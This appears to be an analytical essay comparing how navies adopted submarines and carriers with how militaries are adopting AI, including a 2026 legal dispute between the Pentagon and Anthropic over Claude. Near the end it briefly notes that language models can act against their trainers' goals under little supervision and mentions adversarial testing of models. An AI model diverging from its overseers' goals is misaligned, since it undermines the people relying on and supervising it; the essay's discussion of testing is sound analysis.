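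As early as December 1942, an article for the U.S. Naval Institute called the carrier "an untried weapon no longer" and described battles like Jutland as having practically vanished. The Diplomat's *Rethinking the Technological Story of the Pacific Theater* (2020) reports James FitzSimonds's argument that battleships stayed central into 1944 and 1945. He is right that the navy kept using them, including to protect carriers with anti-aircraft fire and to bombard beaches. But the fleet that reached Japan was built around groups of fast carriers, which could find and defeat an enemy fleet on their own.

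### Learning to fight with several carriers

Thomas Hone (2013), in *Replacing Battleships with Aircraft Carriers in the Pacific in World War II*, calls it a myth that the American navy had a doctrine ready in December 1941 for simply substituting carriers for battleships. Jones agrees, and his best evidence comes from the campaign for the island of Guadalcanal in late 1942. American carriers fought singly or in loose pairs, without standard formations or reliable ways of directing their fighters. By the end of October the navy had lost four of the seven carriers it had when the war began. One of these, the *Wasp*, was lost to a submarine, so its loss shows little about how to fight other carriers. The loss of the *Hornet* at the Battle of Santa Cruz is better evidence. Afterwards the captain of the damaged *Enterprise* wrote, "what is urgently needed is a sound doctrine".

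In March 1943 Admiral King's staff circulated analyses of the previous autumn's battles. Rear Admiral Frederick Sherman proposed keeping several carriers close together and coordinating their launches and landings. A new Pacific Fleet manual, issued in mid-1943, standardized procedures so that commanders could move a carrier from one group to another without retraining its crew. Better radios and radar displays let officers in a dedicated control room track the aircraft around the fleet and direct fighters to meet attackers. By early 1944 Task Force 58, the main American carrier force, was sending a continuous flow of aircraft against Japanese bases, instead of the single pulses described in the Newport war games.

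Jones concludes that the decisive factor was an organization that "learned under fire" rather than prewar planning. This is persuasive for multi-carrier operations, which the navy had scarcely practised. It is less persuasive for the carrier as a weapon, because the navy had spent twenty years training and promoting the aviators who learned in 1942 and 1943. They flew scout bombers developed for battles between carriers, and their deck crews used the methods Reeves had taught the *Langley*'s crew. The navy had also applied the lessons of its early carriers to the design of the *Essex* class, the large carriers that began to join the fleet in 1943. Japan had more combat experience in 1941 and better carrier aircraft, but it trained too few pilots to replace the ones it lost.

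Even the American preparation drew on other countries' wars. In the winter of 1940–41, American observers on British carriers in the Mediterranean saw officers use radar to direct fighters against Italian bombers. Rear Admiral William Halsey tested the method on the *Yorktown* in the summer of 1941, months before Pearl Harbor. Beatty's unfinished plan and the other experiments of the First World War had already suggested what aircraft might do at sea.

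Still, the US Navy had created the bureau, the promotion path and the deck park before any carrier had attacked a fleet in battle, and without settling what carriers were for. In the autumn of 1941 its admirals were still debating whether carriers should sail with the battleships, and its war plans still ended in a battle that the battleships would win. The navy needed the war to make the rest of the fleet serve the carriers.

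## Do combat demonstrations or organizations decide when militaries change?

Combat alone does not decide when militaries change. By the 1920s, submarines had sunk thousands of ships and carriers had done almost nothing in combat, yet the US Navy paid more attention to carriers than to submarines. Scholars of military innovation explain cases like these in several ways, and they disagree mainly about who starts a change and what obstructs it.

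### Who starts the change?

*Military Innovation Studies* (Griffin 2017), a survey of the field, traces much of the field back to the political scientist Barry Posen. Posen's *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984) studies Britain, France and Germany between the world wars. He sees armed forces as large bureaucracies that prefer routine and seldom change much unless forced to. A defeat can force them, as can civilian leaders who start to worry about a rival and intervene. An article in Small Wars Journal explains that civilians know too little about fighting to write new doctrine themselves, so they depend on "mavericks", officers with unconventional ideas who are willing to work with them. In Posen's British case, ministers in the late 1930s pushed the RAF to build up its fighter defences, although most of its leaders preferred bombers. If Posen is right, defeated forces should change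 more than victorious ones, and politicians should be behind most major changes.

Stephen Rosen, who studied the wartime turnover of American submarine captains, doubts that politicians have this much influence. When they promote an officer over his seniors, he often loses his colleagues' respect, and the service can wait until the politicians lose interest. In *Winning the Next War* (1991), Rosen argues that peacetime change starts with senior officers whom the service already respects. They come to believe that the next war will be unlike the last one and develop "a new theory of victory" that explains how to win it. Then they create a promotion path for junior officers who practise the new way of fighting. The change takes hold as those officers reach high rank, which takes about a generation.

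A force at war can't wait that long, and Rosen thinks its problem is usually that it judges progress by a measure that suited its original strategy, and gathers intelligence to match. If the strategy is wrong, the force can work harder without doing any better, and it will not notice until somebody finds a better measure. Haelig, in *Contemporary American Military Innovation*, describes Posen's theory as one of civilian-led innovation and Rosen's as one of competition within a service, for example between gunnery officers and aviators.

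Posen and Rosen ask why a force changes at all. Horowitz (2010), in *The Diffusion of Military Power*, asks how a new way of fighting spreads once someone has shown that it works. A state that wants to copy it needs the money to buy or build the equipment and an organization that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. Horowitz calls this combination adoption capacity. Rich states can usually find the money but often struggle to reorganize.

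Military innovations differ in how much money and reorganization they need. According to *Technology and Military Diffusion*, an E-International Relations article on Horowitz's theory, he rates carrier warfare as needing a great deal of both, and nuclear weapons as needing money but little reorganization. He rates suicide bombing as cheap but very hard for established groups to adopt. The more of either an innovation needs, the more slowly it should spread. Expensive innovations should also favour countries that are already strong, while cheap ones should threaten them.

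Horowitz judges a military's flexibility by how narrowly it defines its main task, how much it spends on experiments, and how long it has gone since a change of regime or defeat in a major war. He expects militaries that have gone a long time without either to be rigid.

### Horowitz's "demonstration point"

In Horowitz's theory, other states start to respond to a military innovation at the "demonstration point", when an action by the first country to adopt it means that "the potential of its full capabilities is reasonably known in the international system". *Book Review*, in the Yale Review of International Studies, quotes this definition and gives Horowitz's clearest example, the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. After the demonstration point, a state can try to adopt or counter the innovation, ally with the leader or stay neutral.

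This theory combines two causes that people tend to treat as alternatives. A demonstration shows everyone that the innovation matters, and money and organization then determine who can adopt it. But the theory is about followers, and it does little to explain a navy that develops a capability before anyone has demonstrated it, as the Americans did with carriers in the 1920s.

The demonstration point is also much easier to find for a bomb than for a submarine. The sinking of three old cruisers in September 1914 was very little evidence of what submarines could do to merchant shipping. The sinkings of early 1917 were much better evidence, but within months convoys were limiting the losses. By 1938 the German naval staff believed that a submarine offensive against Britain would probably fail. When a weapon's value depends so much on the opponent's response, its full potential may never be "reasonably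 known". The Yale reviewer makes a similar objection about carriers, which changed so much over the years that no single event showed what they could do.

Horowitz also sets a high standard for success. *The Diffusion of Military Power* finds, according to a review in Strategic Studies Quarterly, that carriers spread much more widely after the Second World War than carrier warfare did. Most countries preferred to counter American carriers with submarines and anti-ship missiles. The Yale reviewer complains that only the United States has really succeeded by this standard, although France operates a capable carrier. The complaint is partly fair, but Horowitz is right that owning a carrier is very different from being able to fight with a group of them.

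### Change from below

In 2006 the defence analyst Adam Grissom surveyed this literature and found that nearly all of it was about change that starts at the top. According to Griffin, Grissom identified four groups of theories, which concern relations between civilians and officers, rivalry between services, rivalry within a service, and military culture. Grissom urged scholars to also study changes that begin with units in the field.

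Germany designed its 88 mm gun to shoot down aircraft, but German crews in the Spanish Civil War found that it also destroyed tanks. In 1937 the German army reviewed its anti-tank weapons and dismissed the idea of using the gun against tanks. But crews went on doing so in the Second World War, and it became one of the most feared anti-tank weapons of the war.

Scholars took up Grissom's suggestion, helped by the access that Western armies gave them during the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan. They soon found limits to change from below. Griffin cites Sergio Catignani's work on the British army in Afghanistan, which suggests that the institution has less reason to learn when soldiers adapt well on their own. Nina Kollars studied the armed and armoured trucks that American soldiers improvised to protect convoys in Vietnam and Iraq. She found that the soldiers' informal networks solved the immediate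 problem without necessarily producing lasting change. An essay from the Hoover Institution treats change from below and change from above as complementary, which seems right.

Many of the people who mattered in the naval cases held middle ranks. *The Revolution in Military Affairs and the Politics of Innovation* (Sloan 1994) summarizes the findings of Vincent Davis, who studied the US Navy in the 1960s. Davis found that an innovation usually had an advocate ranked between lieutenant commander and captain. The advocate was rarely the inventor, but he understood the technology better than most of his colleagues and paid little attention to how his campaign might affect his career. Thomas Hart, who argued in 1919 for cutting Japan's sea communications, fits this description well.

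### The naval cases side by side

The table compares the naval cases on the causes that these theories emphasize. Many of the entries are rough judgements.

| Case | Prior combat demonstration | Civilian pressure | Promotion path | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British submarines, 1901–14 | None | Slight | No separate one | A large force, but the battle fleet stayed central |
| German commerce warfare, 1914–18 | Some successes in 1914–16 | Mostly against it until January 1917 | None; careers depended on battleships | A new mission, in a navy that otherwise changed little |
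| British convoy, 1917 | Low losses in early convoys | Strong by April 1917 | None | A long delay, then wide use within about six months |
| Submarines in Britain, Germany and the US, 1919–39 | Strong | Mostly against submarines | Weak | Better boats, but navies still prepared for fleet battles |
| American carriers, 1919–41 | None until 1940 | Helpful, especially the law of 1926 | Yes, from 1926 | Much of the reorganization came before the war |
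| Japanese carriers, 1919–41 | Some, from the air war over China | Slight | Partial | Massed carriers, in support of a battleship plan |
| British carriers, 1919–39 | Very little | Harmful; the government gave naval aircraft to the RAF | None | Britain lost its early lead |

### Demonstrated, then neglected

The interwar submarine is the strongest counterexample to the view that a combat demonstration is enough to change a military. The British, German and American navies had fought in the same submarine campaign and had the figures for it, yet each prepared for something else. The British trusted asdic, an early form of sonar, the Germans believed British claims about it, and the Americans wanted submarines to work with the fleet.

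Luttwak offers one reason such beliefs can last. A company that misjudges a new product loses sales, but an armed force in peacetime has no market to correct it. The Royal Navy's confidence in asdic did it very little harm until September 1939.

If Posen's theory rests on defeat alone, the German case counts against it, because Germany had lost the war and its admirals still planned a fleet with ten battleships. Posen can reply that his theory also depends on political leaders backing military mavericks. Karl Dönitz was such a maverick, but no political leader gave the U-boats high priority until 1943. This is a reasonable defence, though it means that defeat does not reliably make a force rethink. Defeat can even make rethinking less likely, since the peace treaty took away Germany's submarines and with them the officers who would have argued for more.

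The case also fits poorly with Horowitz's measure of organizational age. By 1935 Germany had lost a major war and changed its regime twice since 1918, so by this measure its navy should have been one of the most flexible in the world. The US Navy, which had gone through nothing similar in living memory, should have been one of the most rigid, yet it did far more to develop a new kind of warfare. The Yale reviewer suspects that the measure is weak, because an organization may have grown old by being good at adapting. Horowitz's emphasis on experiments fits the case much better, since the US Navy held war games at Newport and annual fleet exercises.

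Submarines were cheap enough for Sweden to buy, and they threatened the strongest naval power, much as Horowitz's theory implies. But all the major navies could afford submarines, so money can't explain which navies used them well.

War did change what navies did. Germany's submarine campaign against commerce began partly with commanders acting on their own initiative. The admirals then pressed for a larger campaign while civilians such as Karl Helfferich tried to restrain them, the reverse of Posen's pattern. By February 1917 the navy had a new mission, but it gave submariners no path to its highest ranks.

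Britain's adoption of convoys fits Posen's theory better. The country was close to defeat, the prime minister was pressing the admirals, and two officers inside the Admiralty had found shipping figures that made convoys look possible. The case fits Rosen's account of wartime change equally well, because the navy had been trying to sink submarines when it should have been counting the merchant ships that arrived. Gautam Mukunda argues that the U-boat threatened something the Royal Navy cared little about, which may also explain the long delay. The losses, the political pressure and the new figures all came in the spring of 1917, so we can't tell from this case which of them was decisive.

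### Adopted before it was proven

American carriers are the strongest evidence for Rosen's argument. William Moffett and Joseph Reeves were senior men with good reputations in the battleship navy, and they made room for younger officers who wanted to fly. Congress reserved carrier commands for aviators in 1926, and by 1941 the navy had a generation of officers who had spent their careers with aircraft.

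Sloan goes further and says that no major innovation in the US Navy supports Posen's theory. That is too strong, because the promotion path came partly from an act of Congress. But Moffett had courted Congress, so civilians were helping an admiral get a change he already wanted. Posen's theory is about civilians forcing change on a resistant service.

Rosen's theory leaves out competition between services. Billy Mitchell's campaign for an independent air force gave even admirals who cared little for flying a reason to support Moffett, because the navy might otherwise lose its aircraft. In Britain an independent air force already controlled naval aircraft, so the navy had few people who could argue for carriers from within. Rosen's, Posen's and Horowitz's theories also all leave out the Washington Treaty of 1922, which gave the US Navy two very large carrier hulls.

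Carriers were also easier to accept because they did not at first threaten anyone in the navy. Sloan observes that military organizations resist change unless it looks like a better way of doing what they already do. Carriers entered the fleet as scouts and spotters for the battleships, so gunnery officers could support them without conceding that the battleship was finished. The idea of the carrier as "a mobile airfield", as The World puts it, came from experiments, war games and the urging of naval aviators. Submariners who wanted to attack merchant shipping had a harder time winning support, because their mission was of little use to the battle fleet and attacking without warning would have been illegal.

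Combat had more to do with Japan's massed carriers, which grew out of the air war over China. Breaking Defense (2023) argues that Japan failed to develop officers with aviation experience and that its naval hierarchy missed the carrier's value compared with the battleship's. This is partly right. Admiral Chūichi Nagumo, who led the carriers at Pearl Harbor and Midway, was a torpedo specialist, and the navy's war plan still ended in a battleship action. But the same navy was the first to put six carriers into one attack, which suggests that its leaders did see the carrier's value. Breaking Defense also notes that Japan produced seven carriers in 1942 and 1943 while the United States produced ninety. The American total must include many small escort carriers, and the gap probably reflects industrial strength more than Japanese attitudes.

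The carrier had been partly demonstrated before the United States entered the war. Nobody had used one in a fleet battle before 1940, but aircraft had bombed ships and harbours in the First World War, and American officers could study the British attack on Taranto and other British operations in the Mediterranean more than a year before Pearl Harbor. It is safer to say that the US Navy laid the foundations before there was any evidence from carrier battles, and then had British evidence to help with the last few steps.

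### How much can seven cases prove?

These cases don't tell us much about whether combat demonstrations or organizations decide when militaries change. There are at least as many possible causes as cases, counting rivalry between services and the naval treaties along with the causes in the table. No navy in the table had both strong evidence from combat and an established promotion path for the new capability. The US Navy might have taken the lesson of the U-boats much more seriously if it had given its submariners a bureau and a career law in 1919, but no case in the table tests this.

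The navies also influenced each other. British airmen trained the Japanese, the Germans accepted British claims about asdic, and American officers watched British carriers use radar to direct fighters. The seven navies are therefore much weaker evidence than they would be if they had worked in isolation.

The theorists have used several of these cases themselves. American carriers are one of Rosen's main examples of peacetime innovation, and Horowitz has a chapter on carrier warfare. Rosen's theory fits the American carriers closely, but this mostly confirms that he described them well. A case he had not used would be a fairer test. The British convoy is the closest to one here, and it fits Posen's theory about as well as Rosen's.

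These cases are famous because of how they turned out, and anyone who studies only the carriers will overrate organizations that are eager for change. Moffett also championed large rigid airships as scouts for the fleet. He died when one of them, the *Akron*, crashed off New Jersey in 1933, and the navy gave up on them within a few years. The same admiral and bureau made carrier aviation work, so a respected leader and a strong organization can also push a navy towards something useless.

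Hindsight also affects our use of the word "neglected." An admiral in 1930 could reasonably think the submarine danger had shrunk, since a submarine campaign had failed to defeat Britain and there was a new device for finding submerged submarines. The mistake was failing to test the device against a clever opponent, and critics could have pointed that out without knowing what would happen in 1940.

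Larger samples have problems too. Horowitz tested his theory on 233 terrorist groups and found that younger ones were more likely to take up suicide bombing, as he would expect if younger organizations are more flexible. But Gilli and Gilli, in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz*, point out that 18 of the 41 groups that adopted it formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have formed because their founders wanted to use suicide attacks, so the result doesn't show whether younger groups were more able to adopt the method or more eager to. When Gilli and Gilli added a measure of how mechanized each group's enemy was, as a proxy for the incentive to use suicide attacks, the effect of age was no longer statistically significant in seven of nine models.

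Horowitz objected that suicide bombers mostly attack fixed targets, so the number of armoured vehicles an enemy has is a poor proxy. Gilli and Gilli concede that it is imperfect and that organization limits the spread of other innovations, including drones. Their main point still holds, and it applies to navies too. By 1913 Germany had submarines that could reach Britain's shipping lanes, but its admiralty did not want to send them there, so it would be a mistake to count this as a failure of capacity.

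Horowitz and Shira Pindyck, in an article summarized by The World, reviewed dozens of earlier studies and found little agreement on what "military innovation" means. Some scholars use the term for changes that others call adaptations of existing weapons or tactics. Much of the field has counted only changes that made forces fight better, which leaves failures out of the comparison. Horowitz and Pindyck count changes intended to increase military power, whether or not they succeeded, so Moffett's airships and Britain's K-class submarines can also qualify if the navy changed how it meant to fight in order to use them.

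They also separate inventing a capability from the slower work of developing it and putting it into practice. Britain had the carrier HMS *Furious* in 1917, but navies spent the next two decades working out what carriers were for. The review doesn't settle whether combat or organization matters more, but it suggests that some scholars who disagree have been explaining different parts of the process.

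### What combat can change quickly

In the naval cases, too, combat changed missions within months. Germany turned to unrestricted submarine warfare in 1917, Britain adopted ocean convoys that summer, and the United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare on the day of Pearl Harbor. Combat also helped the US Navy decide which branch came first. According to *A Strategist's Guide to Disruptive Innovation* (Wirtz 2023), the navy limited its battleship building after Midway to four ships already under construction and cancelled the planned *Montana* class. That broke the hold of the "gun club", the battleship admirals who had run the navy.

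Wirtz thinks that success in battle upsets a service's seniority order and career paths, while Rosen thinks that new career paths have to come first. Both happened in the US Navy. A 1926 law provided the navy with officers who could fight from carriers, without whom Midway would have been a very different battle. The battles of 1942 then put those officers ahead of everyone else. The navy was still debating in late 1941 whether to keep its carriers in a supporting role, and without those battles it might have done so for much longer.

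Combat demonstrations and organizations both affect when militaries change, though I would not call them equal. Before the fighting, organization determines what a force has ready. Afterwards, officers decide what the fighting meant, and the interwar navies show how badly they can misjudge it. Combat has most of its effect in between, and that effect depends on how much new preparation the change requires.

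The Royal Navy already had destroyers and knew how to escort ships, so once the Admiralty decided to use convoys, it could organize them in a few months without a new promotion path or new doctrine. Carriers required trained pilots, specialized aircraft and deck crews, which took years to produce. By 1943 combat had made it obvious that Germany needed submarines that were faster underwater, but the new boats arrived too late to affect the Atlantic campaign.

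## How far does AI resemble the submarine?

The submarine and the aircraft carrier were single weapons that a navy could build around a few missions, whereas armed forces are putting artificial intelligence into drones, targeting software and office work all at once. In *Engines of Power*, Ding and Dafoe (2021) argue that scholars have wrongly treated AI as a narrow advance like the carrier or the atomic bomb. They think electricity is the better comparison, and they contrast it with the submarine. If they are right, the naval cases are a poor guide to what AI will do to armed forces as a whole.

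### Electricity as the comparison

Ding and Dafoe take from economics the idea of a general-purpose technology, one that keeps improving, spreads across many uses and depends on complementary changes. Electricity qualifies, but the screw does not, because every industry uses it for the same purpose, to fasten things together. A factory that only replaced its steam engine with an electric motor saved little energy. The large gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory to suit. The first industrial dynamos, or generators, date from the 1870s, but American manufacturing did not get the full benefit until the 1920s.

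Ding and Dafoe expect a general-purpose technology to improve many things in the armed forces a little, so nobody can foresee its total effect. They also expect it to raise the output of the factories that supply the armed forces. Both effects take decades, because people have to learn new skills and reorganize their work. Militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry should gain most, since most of the money and talent is there. Other scholars, including Michael Horowitz, had suggested that commercial AI might spread quickly and narrow the gap between strong and weak militaries.

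Predictions about electricity in war were badly wrong. Writers in the 1880s and 1890s expected death rays and engines that would deliver shocks on the battlefield. Militaries instead used electricity for searchlights, signalling, firing guns and radio. Bradley Fiske, a US Navy officer who invented more than 130 devices and campaigned to electrify the fleet, wrote in 1904 that radio had "no military usefulness whatever".

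Electricity's effect on industry is harder to measure. Electric motors provided less than 5 per cent of the power in American factories in 1899 and 55 per cent in 1919. Britain had 154 military aircraft in August 1914, and four years later its factories were building 30,000 a year. Cheap electricity surely helped, but so did the government's wartime spending, and these figures don't show how much each contributed.

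Ding and Dafoe's best evidence of delay comes from radio and the electric firing of guns.

| Application | First military version | First use in war | Widespread use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radio in navies | 1900, Britain | 1904–05, Russo-Japanese War | 1914, Britain, with gaps |
| Radio in aircraft | 1916–18 | First World War, to little effect | 1938, Germany |
| Electric gun-firing in navies | Early 1870s, Britain | First World War | 1914, half of the British battle fleet |
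| Electrically powered guns in armies | 1950s, United States | 1960s, Vietnam | 1960s, United States |

The Royal Navy was an early adopter of radio and electric gun-firing, yet it needed about fourteen years for the first and forty for the second. The long gap in the last row probably doesn't show reluctance, because armies had little use for a very fast electric machine gun until they had helicopters to mount it on. The Royal Navy fitted electric gun-firing to half its battle fleet before any war had tested it, as one would expect of an invention that made battleships better at their existing job.

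Radio is the most useful case here, because the US Navy had dozens of sets within five years of Marconi's demonstration but took about fifteen years to integrate radio fully into its operations. Integration was slow because senior officers saw radio as a threat to their authority. It let officials ashore give orders to captains who had previously made their own decisions at sea. The navy gave way only after the First World War, several acts of Congress and executive orders from President Woodrow Wilson.

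### Russia's submarines and Russia's telephones

Ding and Dafoe test their claim about civilian industry by comparing Russia with Britain. The Russian military worked hard at electrification before 1914. It paid for research, trained scientists and was the country's largest buyer of electricity. Its electric mines were good enough for Japan to send a delegation to study them in 1877. But Russian industry relied on foreign suppliers for transformers and measuring instruments, and could not make them when war cut off imports. At the Battle of Tannenberg in 1914, one of the two main Russian armies had 25 telephones. The Germans, who took 100,000 prisoners in the battle, could read detailed Russian marching orders because the Russians lacked the equipment and training to encrypt them.

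Ding and Dafoe find that Russia was much closer to Britain in submarines than in electrification. It had 18 diesel-electric boats before the war, and its best designs matched any abroad. They reason that if a poor economy or a conservative military culture had caused Russia's failure in electrification, it should have held back submarines just as much.

The comparison is suggestive but loose. Russia kept pace with Britain in the quality of its submarines but not in their number, with 22 of all kinds in August 1914 to Britain's 73. Tannenberg was also the army's failure, while submarines belonged to the navy, so the comparison does not hold military culture constant. But the navy had similar trouble with electrical equipment, and had relied on German radios in its war with Japan. Its submarines depended on German engines, which it could no longer get once war with Germany began. Weak industry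 hurt Russia in both technologies, though it hurt electrification more.

Ding and Dafoe also say that submarines affected military power quickly, which is the weakest part of their contrast. They date the first modern submarine to 1900 and its effect to the years before 1914, when all the leading navies had bought substantial numbers. But Germany's unrestricted submarine campaign came seventeen years after the US Navy bought the *Holland*, slightly longer than that navy took to absorb radio. Ding and Dafoe also count electricity from the dynamos of the 1870s, before most of its military uses existed, but count submarines from the first boats worth buying. Submarines took more than fifty years to affect military power if they are counted from the experimental boats of the 1860s.

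This correction strengthens their broader argument. If most navies took decades to understand even a narrow weapon, there is less reason to expect a technology with hundreds of uses to transform militaries quickly. Their other contrasts hold up well, since submarine technology had very few civilian uses and did little for industrial productivity.

### Products inside a general technology

Militaries, however, buy AI in particular products, such as a targeting system or a drone that steers itself over the last stretch to its target. Each has a definite job, a price, users who can complain about it and an enemy trying to defeat it. A self-guiding drone resembles a submarine in all these respects. Its value will fall if the enemy learns to hide from it, much as the U-boat's did when Britain adopted convoys.

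Ding and Dafoe partly concede this. They write that searchlights and radio required different things of the militaries that adopted them, and that the same will be true of AI's applications. Searchlights threatened nobody's authority, and a single demonstration in combat was enough to spread them. Ding and Dafoe recount that after the French used searchlights against the Prussian army besieging Paris, other countries quickly bought them for their armies and navies.

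Daniels, a researcher at Georgetown University, draws a similar conclusion from the carrier in *How revisiting naval aviation's lessons can (and cannot) inform military AI innovation*, the 2023 Breaking Defense article that faulted Japan's naval hierarchy. He expects any near-term transformation to be "hyphenated", for example in AI-cyber or AI-autonomy, and thinks only experiments will show which combinations matter. He recommends that the Pentagon copy the US Navy's habit of experimenting against a particular opponent. American strategists had identified Japan as their main Pacific rival as early as 1905, so later war games could be set in a real ocean against a real enemy. Daniels proposes China as the opponent today.

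This is good advice, but preparing for the right enemy may not be enough. The US Navy's war games had Japan as the opponent but never included the submarine campaign that did so much to defeat it.

Daniels also lists differences between AI and carriers. AI spans every service, private companies lead its development, and a system that works in one setting may fail in another. A comparison can still be useful despite such differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that compare AI with nuclear technology and found that some of their most useful lessons were about what would not transfer. The naval analogy can likewise be examined one feature at a time to see what transfers to AI and what does not.

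### Replacing and copying

A Claude model does not change once the military has installed it, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's ruling in a lawsuit by Anthropic, the American company that makes Claude. Anthropic cannot patch the model like ordinary software. It has to train a complete replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. A new model is therefore more like a new class of submarine than a repair to an old one, except that it can arrive within months.

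This weakens one naval lesson. Britain's early lead in carriers left it with several badly designed ships that it could not afford to replace, and an early buyer of AI models runs much less risk of that. The prompts and workflows a buyer builds around a model are harder to replace. Many of those in Maven, the American targeting system, had been built with Claude, according to Startmag, an Italian news site citing Reuters. The government allowed up to six months to remove Claude, although a source close to Palantir, the company behind Maven, told Scientific American that swapping models was simple.

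Submarines were easy to copy too, so AI differs from them less in this respect than it seems to. Britain bought Holland's design, Sweden bought a few boats, and Krupp offered the US Navy its plans. Navies that copied a design still had to work out how to use it. In 2018 Ryan Hilger, a US Navy engineer and former submarine officer, wrote that AI researchers published their algorithms openly, so the real advantage lay in the data that trained them, and most of the Pentagon's data was probably unusable. The leading companies have since become more secretive about their methods, but his point about military data still seems sound.

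### The pace of improvement

Ding and Dafoe suggested in 2021 that if AI followed electricity's timetable, its most important military effects might not appear until around the 2050s. They counted from the early 2010s, when breakthroughs came in deep learning, the method behind modern AI. Hilger thought new technologies typically took ten to twenty years to produce a new way of fighting, and American carriers and German submarines both fit that range. For AI, counting from the early 2010s, the range would end in the early 2030s.

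The 2050s now look late as an adoption date for particular AI products. American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and by early 2026 it was part of a targeting system in a war with Iran. Submarines took about ten years to develop from the *Holland* to U-9, whereas Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said in September 2026 that the leading AI model changed every month, "maybe every week".

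Ding and Dafoe warned, though, against confusing fast progress in a technology with fast adoption, and the Pentagon's own staff provide good evidence of the difference. In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), an unnamed official says a task that takes four hours on government computers takes 20 minutes at home with a paid Claude subscription. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for general models, did not let this official build AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) or use AI inside an email inbox. Access may have varied, because the Pentagon was already training sailors in Hawaii to build agents that July. The twelvefold difference is only one person's impression, but the official was comparing similar technology in two settings.

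Fast improvement also makes it dangerous to rely on old verdicts. The Admiralty ordered its first submarines only eight months after its own minister had dismissed them. An officer who tried a general model in 2024 and found it useless has learned little about the one available now. Fast improvement also makes it harder to apply Stephen Rosen's account of peacetime innovation, in which change takes hold as junior officers reach high rank. Promoting a generation of specialists takes about twenty years, and by then the systems they trained on will be long gone. The US Navy's yearly revision of its submarines from 1933, guided by crews' complaints, is a better precedent for AI than the promotion of its aviators.

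### Testing

Daniels warns against war games that assume AI will perform consistently. Poor tests had already hidden serious weaknesses in asdic and the Mark 14 torpedo. Such mistakes are easier to make with AI, because a model can behave well on thousands of questions and badly on the next one. The federal court in California accepted as undisputed that language models can give responses that diverge from their trainers' goals, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision.

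A torpedo had a fixed set of faults, which Admiral Lockwood's staff could find and fix one at a time. A new model may bring different faults, so the testing has to start again. But testers can cheaply ask a model a million questions, whereas cost had discouraged the US Navy from testing live torpedoes. The US military tests Claude with prompts that imitate real work and compares its answers with people's. This is sensible, but testing a model against an enemy who is trying to fool it is harder and more important. Dönitz responded to asdic by attacking on the surface at night, which the British trials had left out.

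At a hearing in May 2026, two appeals court judges suggested that this unpredictability could help justify excluding an AI supplier the government did not trust, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

### Who would resist it?

Submarines and carriers each had an obvious rival in the battleship and its commanders, but AI as a whole has none. A general model that drafts reports does not take money from any particular branch, although a self-guiding drone may compete with the people who fly aircraft or drive tanks.

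Resistance to AI might instead resemble resistance to radio, which threatened every captain a little, whatever ship he commanded, because it moved decisions elsewhere. Decision-support systems could also take decisions away from commanders and intelligence staff, so resistance may depend more on rank than on branch. That resistance would also be harder to see than a dispute over battleship budgets.

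A technology that has no rival may also lack a protector. Admiral Moffett and his bureau defended naval aviation. Daniels points out that the Pentagon's central AI office sits at the policy level, while the army, navy and air force build most of the actual systems. Hilger drew a similar lesson from Hyman Rickover, the officer who developed nuclear power for submarines. Rickover got on badly with the navy's ship bureau, but one admiral believed in him and stopped attempts to end the project.

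### Dependence on private companies

The Royal Navy depended on Vickers for submarines, and the US Navy's best submarine engine became reliable partly because railways wanted it. Ding and Dafoe think general-purpose technologies make militaries depend much more on civilian industry. Fiske complained in 1896 that most of the men the navy trained in electricity left for civilian jobs. AI companies have far more civilian customers than military ones, and some of their staff object to military work. In 2018 Google employees protested against the company's part in Project Maven, the programme behind the Maven system, and some resigned.

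The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic shows how this dependence works. Until recently, Claude had been the only model cleared for classified settings, according to Fortune (2026), and Michael said Pentagon leaders had a "whoa moment" when they discovered how much they relied on it. In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough to fight autonomously and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth replied that other suppliers had raised no such concerns and would never hold a veto over the department.

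On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said he was designating the company a supply chain risk, a legal label for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. He also barred military contractors from doing business with it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two different laws. On 27 August the district court in California ruled for the company on most of its claims and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against it for its criticism. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the label under the other law by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation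 Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Later that month Vincent reported that seventeen former officials supported the request. The request was apparently still undecided on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant it.

The Pentagon's case is understandable. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) argues that a military cannot plan properly if an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses of its product. The Pentagon had also argued that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. By August the government had backed away from that claim, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has installed it. Anthropic's power came from the contract and from deciding whether to supply the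 next model. Because models are improving so quickly, losing access to the next one could matter a great deal.

Naval suppliers offered no real precedent for a company that set limits on how its customer could fight. The Admiralty's quarrel with Vickers was about late deliveries. But the lesson about relying on one supplier applies almost unchanged to AI. Michael told reporters that depending on a single model had been a mistake, regardless of the dispute with Anthropic.

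The Pentagon moved away from its supplier much faster than the Admiralty, which had to give Vickers two years' notice. Michael said that by 10 September 2026, about six months after Trump's order, around 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved off Claude, and that Maven had switched months earlier. He also said that users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an interest in describing the change as a success, but the military clearly had other suppliers to turn to.

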